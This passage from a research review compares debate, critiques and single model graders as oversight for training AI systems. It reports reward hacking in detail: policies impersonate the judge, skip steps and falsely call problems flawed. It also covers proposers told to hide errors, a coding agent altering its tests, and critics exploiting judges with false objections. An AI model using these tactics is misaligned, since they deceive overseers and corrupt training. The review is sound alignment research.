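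The critic's contribution also depended on the judge's prompt. The original prompt told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through its own example. When the researchers read some of the wrong verdicts, they found that the judge had reported faults that didn't exist. In one case it claimed that a program corrupted the last item in a list when a certain index was −1, although the line above ruled that case out. With a simpler prompt, the original judge scored 0.746 alone and 0.847 with a critique, so the critic's contribution fell from 0.185 to 0.101. The researchers didn't try the simpler prompt on the logic puzzles, so the gains with Gemini and Opus may partly reflect a prompt that lowered the single grader's accuracy.

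These results support the sceptic's claim that a better single grader could find much of what the critic finds. About three quarters of the critic's original contribution disappeared when the judge was as large as the critic. The remaining gain was small, between 0.046 and 0.057 depending on the prompt, but a strong grader working alone didn't achieve it. The critique also used extra computation. Adding a second consultant, which used more computation without providing criticism, didn't close the gap to debate, but a single grader allowed to reason for longer would be a stricter control.

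### When the judge checks the critique

The difference between checking a critique and summarising it is clearest in the transcripts. In one ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the proposer claimed that the output grid consisted of four copies of the input, two of them flipped. Under consultancy, Opus 4.5 accepted the proposed grid after checking that it fitted this rule, but didn't test the rule on the worked examples, one of which contradicted it. Under debate, the critic objected that the input appeared more than once in the proposed output, but then dropped the point. The judge checked the objection anyway, found that the input appeared exactly once in each of the five worked examples, and rejected the grid, which was wrong in 165 cells.

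In 89–100% of the false positives on the logic puzzles, the judge accepted the proposer's rule and checked only against that rule. On the programming problems, the gpt-oss and small Qwen judges usually erred by repeating a debater's claims as though they had checked them.

For gpt-oss, adding a critic seems to have made the judge do less of its own checking. The judge did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, 31% under full debate and 16% after a single critique. Its macro-F1 hardly changed, so it was apparently relying on the debaters for checking it had done itself under consultancy. For the small Qwen pair, the share fell from 67% under consultancy to 53% under full debate.

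A language model, Claude Opus, measured these rates by filling in a questionnaire about each transcript, and no human had checked a sample of its answers. One of the judges it assessed, Opus 4.5, is from its own model family, and it gave that judge rates of 98–100%. Each rate is based on 51 to 89 transcripts, so the margin of error is about 10 to 13 points, far too small to explain a fall from 67% to 16%.

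A more serious problem is that these figures cover only right verdicts, so they don't prove that the successful judges verify. A judge can show its work on those verdicts and still accept the critic's errors elsewhere. In their later write-up, Elasky and colleagues say that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping". On the large Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases in a class that it gets right) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. A judge that always copied the critic would score 1 and 0, so this one resisted some bad critiques. But critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, where the judge would also do worse alone.

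The judge was only about as accurate as the critic, so much of the gain in labelling amounts to AI feedback from a stronger grader. The judge becomes necessary when nobody can trust the critic's verdict, such as when training has rewarded the critic for attacking every answer.

Other studies confirm that a more knowledgeable debater isn't enough if the judge can't check the arguments. In the experiments of Carro and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 debated and three small open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters judged. The gap in ability was much larger than in most of Elasky and colleagues' pairs. All three judges still became less accurate, though the drop was significant only for Gemma-3-4B. In 2024, Gemma 7B also did worse with debate than alone when no information was hidden from it. Those debaters had to argue assigned sides, so half the arguments a judge heard were for a wrong answer,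 which makes checking even more important.

### Faulty answer keys

All these comparisons depend on knowing which answers are correct. In an earlier round of experiments, Elasky and colleagues traced a poor result for debate to errors in BigCodeBench, a widely used set of 1,140 Python tasks. After a debate, the judge accepted 90% of the programs the benchmark counted as wrong, compared with 30% as a single grader. One task was to produce a series covering a range of dates, including both endpoints. The range from 1 to 10 January contains ten days, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, the judge accepted them, and the benchmark counted this as a mistake by the judge.

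An automated review then flagged 646 of the 1,140 tasks for at least one flaw, such as an ambiguous description or a broken test. This makes the explanation plausible. But researchers have more reason to look for errors in the answer key after a bad result than after a good one. The main experiments also used other benchmarks, so they don't show how debate would have done on a corrected BigCodeBench.

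Maths has a related weakness, which is why the original preprint left it out of the main results. The answer key contains only the final number, and a solution can reach the right number by a bad argument. In one pilot debate, the proposer assumed that a sequence was the best possible, the critic agreed without proving it, and the answer was correct. A critic that objected to the gap would have made a fair point, but the judge would have lost accuracy by accepting it. The three maths rows therefore deserve less weight than the five on code and logic.

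### Why rebuttals added so little

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Full debate and a single critique led to the same verdict on 99.2% of the puzzles with Gemini and 94.1% with Opus, and on 96.3% of the programming problems with the large Qwen pair. Elasky and colleagues' explanation is that once the judge has seen the objection and will check it, more argument rarely changes its verdict.

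When rebuttals changed verdicts, they didn't improve them. On code, they moved the small Qwen pair's judge from rejection to acceptance 104 times and from acceptance to rejection 28 times, with no gain in macro-F1. On maths, the same pair scored 0.625 both as a single grader and with one critique, but 0.575 after full debate, so its score fell only after the debaters exchanged rebuttals. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues also found no significant difference between one round of debate and three.

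On the pairs that gained, a single critique without rebuttals improved verdicts about as much as full debate, for between a quarter and a half of the price. For the large Qwen pair on code, a verdict cost about 1.6 cents from the single grader, 2.1 cents with one critique and 5.9 cents with full debate, not counting writing the answer. On the puzzles, the figures were 6, 13 and 49 cents with Gemini, and 43 cents, 76 cents and $1.55 with Opus. Elasky and colleagues recommend dropping the rebuttals only for labelling, because a proposer that has to defend its answers in training might learn something that a fixed set of answers can't reveal.

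## Training against a judge with and without an opponent

During training, the policy writes new answers at every step and learns which ones the judge accepts, so a judge that starts out reliable can become unreliable without changing. Only a training experiment can show whether a critic prevents this, because a fixed set of answers doesn't adapt to the judge. In the most direct experiment, published in August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained the same policy against the same judge with and without a critic.

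### How the experiment worked

The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the frozen judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller public model. The tasks came from a proprietary collection of competition-style maths problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The researchers trained the policy on a random half of the problems and used the other half only to measure its progress.

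The researchers had the correct answers but withheld them from training, except in one comparison run that used a verifiable reward. This imitates a task without an answer key while still letting them count the judge's mistakes.

In all the other runs, the judge's eight votes determined the reward. One model played both proposer and critic, and in each role it could reason privately before writing the text the judge read. The judge had to rule on the final answer, regardless of the reasoning.

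The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, but even with verifiable rewards it peaked only about 11 points above the judge. People supervising a superhuman system would face a far larger gap in ability.

### How a single grader fails during training

Kenton and colleagues tracked the reward, the policy's accuracy and the judge's reliability. For reliability, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the judge's yes/no verdicts match the truth. The MCC is 1 if the judge is always right, 0 if its verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if it is always wrong.

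Suppose a policy answers 700 of 1,000 problems correctly both early and late in training, but its solutions become more persuasive.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers the judge accepts (out of 700) | 630 | 693 |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts (out of 300) | 90 | 270 |
| Average reward | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Judge's accuracy | 84% | 72% |
| Judge's MCC | 0.61 | 0.22 |

To get the MCC, multiply the two kinds of right verdict, subtract the product of the two kinds of wrong verdict, and scale the result. Early on, the judge accepts 720 answers and rejects 280, so

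MCC = (630 × 210 − 90 × 70) / √(720 × 280 × 700 × 300) = 0.61.

The reward rises by a third even though the policy solves no more problems. Plain accuracy greatly understates the damage because it gives too high a score to a judge that accepts answers too readily. The MCC falls when a judge accepts wrong answers or rejects correct ones, so it can reveal a misleading proposer or a misleading critic.

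In the actual single-grader runs, the reward kept rising while the MCC steadily fell. Accuracy first rose past the judge's own 66.7%, so training against a single grader can produce a policy that outperforms it, but accuracy soon peaked and declined. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues say that a policy trained directly on a model's verdicts learned to hack the judge in every set-up they tried.

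MCC can fall without reward hacking, because as a policy improves, its easy mistakes disappear and the remaining ones are harder for any judge to catch. In these runs, however, accuracy fell too, and the transcripts show the policy writing commentary in the voice of the judge or of an opponent instead of doing better maths. This commentary appeared in 90% of its answers about 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. For example, the solution to the letter-typing problem with the wrong answer 128 includes the lines "Very easy to follow. Correct. Easy win." The policy also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared some problems flawed.

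The prompt may have suggested the impersonation. It contains a warning to the proposer that an opponent called Bob will look for errors and that a judge will decide, and the paper includes no separate version for the runs without an opponent. The policy might have found different tricks with a different prompt.

The judge's weights never changed, but its written replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it increasingly repeated the policy's steps instead of checking them.

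A further experiment suggests why persuasion spreads so easily. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the usual problems, the policy trained with verifiable rewards did much better on those problems than on new ones. With the judge's rewards, this difference was much smaller, even though accuracy on new problems suffered. They conclude that tricks for convincing a judge carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. For example, the policy can add a line praising the solution's logic to any answer, while a method for counting typing orders helps only with similar problems.

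Much smaller models show the same failure. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school maths problems against frozen judges. Across 12 pairings of model and judge, accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four points, yet the judge accepted more answers in every pairing where Wang recorded acceptance. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, acceptance of the smaller model's answers rose from 57% to 91% while their accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a 1-billion-parameter judge, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%.

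As a control, Wang used the same training recipe but rewarded correct final answers. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the recipe could improve that policy when the reward was accurate. The smaller policy made no detectable gain even with this reward.

Wang's judges accepted some ordinary errors. One solution adds 5, 8 and 28 pictures and gets 31 instead of 41, and a judge with nearly five times as many parameters as the policy accepts it. If a judge overlooks a wrong sum in a fluent solution, a policy can exploit that judge without impersonating anyone.

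*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes similar weaknesses in model judges that monitor for cheating during training. The judges missed more cheating when the policy's program printed a message such as "All tests passed!", though the correlation was tiny (−0.035). More accurate idealised monitors led to better policies, but real model judges did worse than their accuracy predicted. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers may therefore overestimate its usefulness in training.

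### What changed when a critic took part

With a critic, the reward rose less, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling. Late in training, the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it didn't develop the hacking behaviour seen in the single-grader runs.

| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
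|---|---|---|---|
| Single grader | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Verifiable reward | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Verifiable rewards serve as an approximate upper bound, so the distance between the first and last rows is what a perfect judge might have added. Debate recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

of it.

Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher than the single grader's, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident. The calculation treats all answers as independent, whereas answers to the same problem tend to be right or wrong together. If the effective sample size were a quarter of the number of answers, the probability would be about 93%. Even if the answers were independent, the intervals would allow a gain of anywhere from about 0.7 to 3.5 points. The 45% is therefore rough, and it also depends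 on a single run with verifiable rewards.

Three of the four debate runs had different word limits for the critic, and the fourth used a different prompt. They reached similar peaks, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one particular setting.

The researchers also tested whether the debaters were cycling through strategies without improving, as Irving and colleagues had feared in 2018. They couldn't tell from a steady win rate, because both players might be changing at the same speed, so they matched each debater against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. The proposer improved for roughly the first 40% of training and the critic for roughly the first 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and no clear cycles appeared.

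### Why holding the peak matters more than two points

The single grader's 72.6% comes from the point of highest accuracy in each run, which the researchers found by checking answers against the answer key. A developer who needs a model judge has no answer key, and the reward keeps rising after accuracy has peaked, so it doesn't show when to stop training.

In one of Wang's pairings, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on new problems fell from about 65% after 40 steps of training to 43% after 150. Over the whole run, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 78% to 99%. Someone relying on the judge to choose a version would have kept the last one, which was more than 20 points less accurate than the version at step 40.

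People could look for the peak by auditing the policy, but this takes a lot of work. Estimating an accuracy of about 73% to within two points either way requires around 1,900 checked answers. At ten minutes each, that is more than 300 hours for each version the developer tests. A smaller audit could detect a large fall in accuracy, but probably only after the peak.

Under debate, training past the peak reduced accuracy only slightly, at least over the length of these runs. The practical comparison is therefore between a debate-trained policy's accuracy at almost any late point and a single-grader policy's accuracy when the developer happens to stop. That difference can be much larger than the 2.1 points between their peak accuracies.

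Reward hacking might also do harm that accuracy doesn't measure. In the blog post, Kenton and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that earns its reward by altering the tests meant to check its program. If training rewards such behaviour often enough, the model might learn more generally that the ends justify the means. They see preventing this as the main reason to train with debate. Debate reduced one kind of reward hacking in the maths experiments, but those experiments didn't test whether it prevents the wider change in behaviour.

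### A weaker judge and the value of a rebuttal

In a second set of runs, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The judge could then hardly solve the problems itself and had to rely more on what the debaters wrote. The researchers trained policies with a single grader, with one critique, and with a critique followed by a rebuttal from the proposer.

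The single-grader policy hacked the weakened judge even faster than it hacked the standard judge. A critique helped the weakened judge stay reliable, and adding a rebuttal helped more. Accuracy on new problems improved in the same order. The policy trained with a rebuttal and the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as one trained with a single critique and the standard judge. Preliminary runs with the standard judge showed no advantage from a rebuttal, which the researchers attribute to that judge already being reliable without one.

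In one transcript from these runs, the proposer correctly found that *x* + *y* = 448/81, given *y* = ¾*x* and *x^y* = *y^x*. The critic named no error but urged the judge to examine the proposer's calculus very carefully. In the rebuttal, the proposer replied that the derivative was standard and explained its purpose. The judge then dismissed the critique and ruled for the proposer in a few sentences. Without the rebuttal, a judge with so little room to reason might have taken the vague warning seriously, although a single transcript can't show that the rebuttal changed the ruling.

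These results count against the sceptic's fourth premise, that the judge's weaknesses limit debate and AI feedback alike. Weakening the judge harmed debate, but adding a turn of argument made up for much of the harm. This remedy isn't available for AI feedback from a single grader, which involves no turns of argument.

It is less clear why a weaker judge leads to faster hacking. Kenton and colleagues say that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. Wang tested whether this gap in ability matters or whether the judge's own ability to tell right answers from wrong ones does. In one comparison chosen in advance, the judge with the larger advantage over its policy lost reliability 3.5 times sooner, which contradicts the explanation based on the gap. That judge was also slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. But Wang cautions that the 12 pairings, only one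 of which had a judge smaller than the policy, can't formally separate the two explanations. The weakened-judge runs can't either, because removing a judge's reasoning both widens the gap and makes the judge itself less reliable.

### Debaters with instructions to mislead

Kenton and colleagues also told some proposers to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. They trained these proposers with a single grader and with a normally prompted critic, using both the standard and the weakened judge. In another set-up with the weakened judge, they told the critic to argue for the wrong verdict too.

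Early in training, the deceptions were clumsy. In one problem, the proposer had to find the smallest whole number for which the number itself and its square root, cube root and so on up to the eighth root, with each root rounded down, are all different. It worked through several cases, found no solution in any of them, and answered 1,024 anyway. The judge at first miscalculated the eighth root and claimed that 1,024 was the known answer to this competition problem. But it kept checking, found that the seventh and eighth roots both round down to 2, and rejected the answer.

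Deceptions that fail like this earn little reward, which helps explain why the proposers learned to disregard the instruction. Their accuracy also recovered to about the usual peak with a single grader, so the recovery didn't depend on having an opponent. The opponent's benefit was much the same as in the main experiment. With the standard judge, the judge again stayed more reliable under debate than with a single grader.

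With the weakened judge, the single-grader policy told to deceive hacked more slowly than one given the normal prompt. The researchers think it spent about the first 20% of training learning to ignore the instruction, and by then its rewards were so high that it had less to gain from hacking. When both debaters were told to mislead, the judge's verdicts were less reliable, but the proposer still reached about the same peak accuracy as in ordinary debate.

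In a later debate-training experiment, Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that recovery was slower on the one topic where the debaters were told to underperform, and that longer debates slowed it further.

### Whether debate only slowed the training down

Debate used a lower learning rate (which sets how far each update moves the model's weights) and split batches, so the proposer changed much more slowly from step to step. A policy that changes slowly also takes longer to discover how to fool a judge.

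The debate runs used a quarter of the single grader's learning rate, which alone could account for a large delay in hacking. If progress is proportional to the learning rate, a full debate run gets only as far as the first quarter of a single-grader run of the same length. The single-grader policy was impersonating the judge or an opponent in 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through its run. A sceptic could reasonably argue that the debate runs stopped before hacking had time to develop.

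The obvious control is a single-grader run at the lower learning rate. Neither the paper by Kenton and colleagues nor its appendices report one. The three single-grader runs in the main comparison differ only in their random seeds.

The weakened-judge experiment has a related problem. The whole batch trains the policy to write solutions when there is a single grader, but only about half does with a critique and about a third with a rebuttal, because the rest trains the other turns. The judge's reliability held up worst with the single grader, better with a critique, and best with a rebuttal. Slower training of the solutions would also produce this ranking.

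But a slowdown doesn't easily explain all of the difference. Running the single-grader training more slowly should stretch its curves without changing their shape, so accuracy should still rise, peak and fall. Under debate, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and held for most of the rest, whereas with the single grader it peaked quickly and then fell. Accuracy also peaked higher under debate, but this is weaker evidence because smaller updates sometimes lead to a better model.

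The weakened judge with one critique was much less reliable than the standard judge. If the runs with the weakened judge used the same reduced learning rate, a low rate isn't enough to protect a judge that is easy to fool. Slower training probably explains some of the delay in hacking, but how much is unknown.

The answer matters in practice because lowering the learning rate requires no critic and far less engineering. Another possible defence is to limit how far the policy can move from its starting point. Kenton and colleagues mention constrained optimisation of this general kind as an alternative to debate. They expect debate to work better as models grow more capable, but they don't compare the two.

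Measuring how far the policy's answers have drifted from those of the starting model would give a fairer comparison than counting training steps. Wang measured this drift, as KL divergence, along with the number of steps before a judge was fooled. In the comparison where one judge lost reliability much sooner, it did so after less than half as much drift, so faster training couldn't explain the difference. If a judge in debate remained more reliable than a single grader at the same amount of drift, slower training couldn't explain debate's advantage either.

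### One subject and one experiment

Kenton and colleagues' debate-training results all come from maths problems with a single correct final answer. They warn that on subjective tasks, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from flattering or merely plausible arguments. For future experiments on such tasks, they propose training a small policy against a small judge and using a more powerful model in place of the answer key. This would make it possible to measure the results, but not to detect mistakes that both judges make.

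Grading only the final answer also limits how much a critic can help, because a flawed step doesn't prove that the answer is wrong. A judge that confirms the flaw may still have to solve the problem itself. Debate might do better where the judge could reject a solution for flawed reasoning.

Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment exactly, because the problems and the training algorithm are proprietary. No independent replication seems to have appeared since August 2026. Newer work has mostly examined single graders, as Wang did. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), for example, tries to predict reward hacking before training begins. Kenton and colleagues discuss the nearest comparison, a concurrent experiment with a similar design but easier maths problems and a smaller model. Debate training made the proposer more accurate there too, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with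 spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse.

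## Whether the benefit comes from the contest, the critique or the extra computation

Adding a critic to training adds computation, because another model reads the answer and reasons about it. It also adds a second opinion, usually from a stronger model than the judge, and an opponent, because the critic is rewarded more when the judge rejects the answer. According to premise 3 of the sceptic's argument, a single grader could find whatever the critic finds with the same amount of computation. If so, the extra computation should account for all of debate's gain.

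A clean test would train the same policy four times and change one thing at a time.

| Source of the reward | What a gain over the row above would show |
|---|---|
| Single grader | |
| Single grader with as much computation as a debate | Extra computation helps |
| Judge with a fixed, untrained critic | A second opinion helps more than the same computation spent by the judge |
| Judge with a critic trained to win | The contest helps |

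No published experiment seems to cover all four rows. The main result of Kenton and colleagues compares the first row with the last, so it can't show which of the changes in between mattered.

### More votes from the same judge

The simplest way to give a single grader more computation is to ask it more often. Suppose that in the set-up of Kenton and colleagues, each vote has a 0.6 probability of favoring a persuasive wrong answer. The average reward for that answer is 0.6 with their eight votes and would still be 0.6 with eighty. The extra votes make the reward less noisy, but they don't reduce the incentive to give the wrong answer.

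A majority vote would let the wrong answer pass more often, 73% of the time with nine votes and 97% with 81. Repeated sampling removes random errors but not the consistent errors that reward hacking exploits.

Longer reasoning is a more serious alternative to debate, because it can change the judge's verdict. But a judge doesn't always reason for as long as it is allowed to. In the single-grader runs, the grader's replies became much shorter as the policy learned to fool it, so allowing longer replies might have changed very little.

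### Two consultants instead of a debate

Another control replaces the debate with two consultants who produce as much text as two debaters but never read each other's arguments. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* used this control with questions about short stories that the judge could not read. Each question had two candidate answers, and each debater or consultant gave two speeches arguing for one of them.

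| What the judge received | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants on opposite sides, scored separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants on opposite sides, read together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Adding a second consultant closed seven points of the nine-point gap between a single consultant and a debate. This suggests that most of the gain came from hearing a case for each answer and comparing the two, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the extra computation. That would have required a single consultant to write four speeches for the same answer.

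The last two points don't seem to come from rebuttals. The judge was just as accurate when each side had a single turn and couldn't reply, and the researchers found little evidence that refutation swayed it. They suggest that training with an opponent taught the models better habits. By the end of training, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start. The consultants quoted 70% fewer, though with so much variation that the drop is barely significant, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first.

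The debaters' skills also carried over to another judge better than the consultants' did. Across stages of training, debaters' win rates with the trained judge and with an untrained GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, so they had apparently learned more tricks that worked on one particular judge.

The judge's accuracy rose by four points as the debaters trained but showed no clear trend as the consultants trained, even when the judge read two consultants together. That difference could matter more than the two-point gap, since developers want a method that gets better as models do. But the researchers trained each consultant to persuade the judge on its own and paired consultants only for testing. Training them in pairs might have raised the judge's accuracy too.

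Elasky and colleagues got a different result on programming problems, where the judge could see everything. Two consultants each wrote and defended their own program, and the judge ruled on both. With the large Qwen pair, adding the second consultant raised macro-F1 from 0.695 to 0.717, a difference that could be chance (*p* = .24). Full debate scored 0.833. Even the upper end of the 95% interval for the second consultant's gain was 0.056, about 40% of the gap between one consultant and full debate.

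With the small Qwen pair, the second consultant lowered macro-F1 from 0.694 to 0.638. This result is less informative about debate, because debate had no advantage to explain on that pair. Elasky and colleagues call both experiments preliminary and ran neither on the logic puzzles.

The two studies are consistent because the second consultant added something different in each. In the short-story experiment, it had to argue for the other answer, so the judge always heard evidence on both sides. In the programming experiment, it could write a program with the same bug as the first consultant's and defend it just as confidently. The judge doesn't learn where to look from more advocacy of that kind, whereas a critic has to address the program it is given.

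### Best-of-N as a stand-in for training

The short-story and programming controls measure verdicts. To measure the effect on the answers themselves, Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N selection instead of training. Unlike a training run in which both roles share one set of weights, this let the researchers strengthen the proposer without changing the critic, or strengthen both.

For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, about 52,500 model calls in total. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, then answered in a single word whether the solution was correct. The solution's score was the probability the judge gave to "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

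From such a pool, the researchers could calculate what selection of any strength would choose. If a pool has *N* solutions, best-of-*n* picks the one ranked *r*-th from the bottom with probability

(*r*/*N*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)^*n*.

With 50 solutions and *n* = 10, the top solution is selected 18% of the time and one of the top ten is selected 89% of the time. The same formula applies to the critic's choices, but with the ranking reversed to favor the lowest score. The proposer's selection then uses each solution's average score under those choices.

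The main experiment used 28 questions: ten programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 (an easier predecessor of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles described earlier), and theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet solved on more than 5% but no more than 60% of attempts, so that selection could improve the results.

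| | Code | Logic puzzles | Lean proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger selection, no critic | Overfits to the judge | About 20 points more accurate | Overfits to the judge |
| Adding a fixed critic | More accurate | More accurate | More accurate |
| Optimising that critic | No detectable change | No detectable change | No detectable change |
| Adding a rebuttal | More accurate | More accurate | Less accurate |
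| Longer thinking by the proposer, no critic | Worse than debate | Worse than debate | Better than debate |

Overfitting here means the judge rates the selected solutions higher while fewer of them are correct. The fixed critic reduced overfitting on code and Lean, where the judge accepted fewer solutions and more of the selected ones were correct. The pattern was broadly the same with two other debaters (GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2), with two other judges, and on 30 more questions drawn at random from those Sonnet solved only sometimes.

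The last row of the table controls for computation. The researchers let Sonnet think for as many tokens as the longest complete debate contained, then selected among the new solutions without a critic. Accuracy improved on all three kinds of question, but debate still did better on two of them. On Lean, the extra thinking did better. A plausible reason is that a single invalid line makes a proof fail, and criticizing the line doesn't repair it.

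This control is less strict than it looks. It gives the extra tokens to the proposer, whereas premise 3 is about the grader. It also matches the length of only one debate. Matching the debate condition's total computation would have taken far more, because that condition drew on a pool of critiques for every solution.

A second check tests premise 3 more directly. On the programming problems, the researchers let the judge reason before answering and sampled it eight times per transcript. This made the single grader noticeably more useful, as the sceptic would expect, but barely changed the results with a critic. The critic still helped the judge more than the extra reasoning did. Because the critic was the stronger model in this experiment, the result supports the objection that premise 3 overlooks which model does the extra computing.

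### Why optimising the critic made no detectable difference

In this calculation, the "unoptimised critic" score for each solution is an average over all the critiques in its pool, so the proposer faces something like a panel of 50 critics rather than one. A follow-up comment on Arcadia Alignment's post uses the same number of critiques to separate the effect of averaging the judge's scores over all of them from the effect of keeping only the most damaging one. Averaging had a large effect, while picking the most damaging critique added very little, except on code when the proposer could also give a rebuttal.

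Suppose, for example, that a correct solution always scores 0.7, while a wrong one scores 0.9 if the critique misses its bug and 0.1 if the critique finds it.

| Share of critiques that find the bug | Wrong solution's average score | Its score against the best of ten critiques |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If 40% of critiques identify the bug, the wrong solution's average score is already below 0.7. A stronger critic lowers that score further without changing which solution ranks first. If only 10% identify it, the wrong solution still has the higher average, but selecting the strongest critique reverses the order. If none do, selection can't help and may do harm by favoring the most convincing false criticisms of correct solutions.

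The effect of optimising the critic varied across the ten programming problems, which is hidden when results are averaged over all of them. It helped on five problems, because the stronger critiques were better at working out a numerical counterexample. On another, even the strongest critic found no counterexample, and optimising it made the proposer less accurate.

One of the helpful cases is less reassuring on closer inspection. The problem is to find the expected number of steps for a random walk to visit every node of a tree with *N* arms of length *M*. The proposer had guessed the formula *NM*(*NM* + *N* − 1) because it gave the right value, 20, for the one sample with *N* = *M* = 2. A weak critique concluded that the formula matched several small cases, and left the judge's score at 0.59. A strong critique tried two arms of length 1, where the formula gives 6, and claimed that the true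 value was 4. The score dropped to 0.

The true value is 5. The first step reaches one of the two end nodes and the second returns to the centre. From there, each attempt has an even chance of reaching the other end, and each failure adds two steps, so the rest of the walk takes three steps on average. Both the formula and the critic's correction were wrong. The judge answers in one word, so it had no room to redo the calculation and may have responded to the critique because it looked like a counterexample. Selecting critiques that convince such a judge will sometimes select wrong ones.

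Arcadia Alignment doesn't conclude that training a critic is useless. Its method becomes noisier as selection grows stronger, because the result depends on fewer critiques from each pool. On code with rebuttals, stronger critics seemed to help slightly when the proposer was also strong, but the confidence intervals were too wide to be sure. There were only ten programming problems, so one could move the average by up to ten points.

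### Frozen critics in training

This is hard to reconcile with a result that Kenton and colleagues report in one sentence. If a fixed critic provides nearly all the benefit, their preliminary training runs with frozen critics should have beaten the single grader. Those runs did no better, and possibly worse, though the researchers give no figures or training curves.

The biggest difference between best-of-10 selection and training is probably the amount of optimisation. Best-of-10 can make an answer at most ten times as likely. If a policy impersonates the judge in one answer out of a thousand, selection can raise that to about one in a hundred. Under training against a single grader, the habit spread to 90% of answers. Training can also spread a trick learned on one problem to all the others, whereas selection only chooses among answers to the same question. A fixed critic might therefore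 be good enough at first but fail once the proposer has learned what the critic misses.

On this account, both results could be right. A run with a frozen critic should then do better than the single grader at first and get worse later, as the proposer learns to exploit the critic. The best-of-N results hint faintly at this, since in some cases accuracy with a fixed critic was starting to bend downwards as selection grew stronger. Arcadia Alignment suggests that an optimised critic may become useful only at that point.

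The debaters also differed in whether they could reason privately. To save money, Arcadia Alignment switched off Sonnet's hidden reasoning, so its critic often claimed a flaw, retracted it in the next sentence, and moved on to another. By the time it reached a real error, the judge had reason to distrust it. Kenton and colleagues' critic could discard false leads before writing anything the judge would see. Training can reward that kind of search, whereas picking the best of ten critiques written without hidden reasoning only selects a lucky one. This helps explain why optimising the critic did so little in Arcadia's experiment, but not why frozen critics failed in Kenton and colleagues'.

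The judges also differed. A judge that can only answer in one word can hardly check a program, so any competent critique supplies analysis it lacks. The judge in the training experiment could reason for thousands of words, so it had less to gain from an untrained critic. This is also why the critic's advantage on code shrank, but didn't vanish, when Arcadia Alignment let its judge reason.

Averaging over a pool may matter less in training than in selection. Under best-of-N, a proposer can win because its one critique happens to miss the bug, and averaging removes that luck. In training, the policy is updated on many critiques across thousands of answers, so the effects of missed bugs partly cancel out. The panel effect could therefore make a fixed critic look better under best-of-N than in a training run with one critique per answer.

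Neither result is strong evidence alone, since one rests on 28 questions and the other on unpublished preliminary runs. For now, the evidence that a critique helps is considerably stronger than the evidence that a trained opponent is needed. Researchers could settle the question with little extra work by extending an existing experiment to train one policy against a frozen critic and another against a learning critic, with the same judge and learning rate, and publishing both curves.

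### Stronger single graders

Kenton and colleagues tried two ways to improve the grader without adding a critic, and both did worse than the ordinary single grader.

In the first, the judge chose the better of two solutions to the same problem, and the chosen solution earned a reward of 1 while the other earned 0. The researchers hoped that a correct solution would make a wrong one next to it less convincing. They used seven votes instead of eight to match the baseline's total number of judgments. The policy learned to hack this judge faster than the ordinary judge.

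When a judge picks the better of two solutions, correctness can decide the winner only if one is right and the other is wrong. If the policy is right 70% of the time and its answers are independent, that is true of only 42% of pairs. In the other 58%, the reward depends on whatever else the judge likes. Answers to the same problem are usually correlated, which makes the share of such pairs even larger. When both solutions are wrong, one still gets the full reward, whereas a judge that grades each solution separately can reject both.

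In the second variant, the policy had to write its solution as numbered steps of limited length, so that the judge could check small pieces in order. Accuracy peaked lower than with the ordinary grader and later fell faster. The researchers suspect that the formatting rules interfered with the policy's mathematics. Neither variant gave the grader more computation, so these failures don't refute premise 3, but they do show that a seemingly sensible change to a grader can make training worse.

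A larger judge is a more promising alternative. Elasky and colleagues' large Qwen pair allows a rough comparison at similar amounts of computation, because the larger model reads each program once in every row below.

| How the larger model takes part | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| It judges alone | 0.80 |
| It criticises and the smaller model judges | 0.85 |
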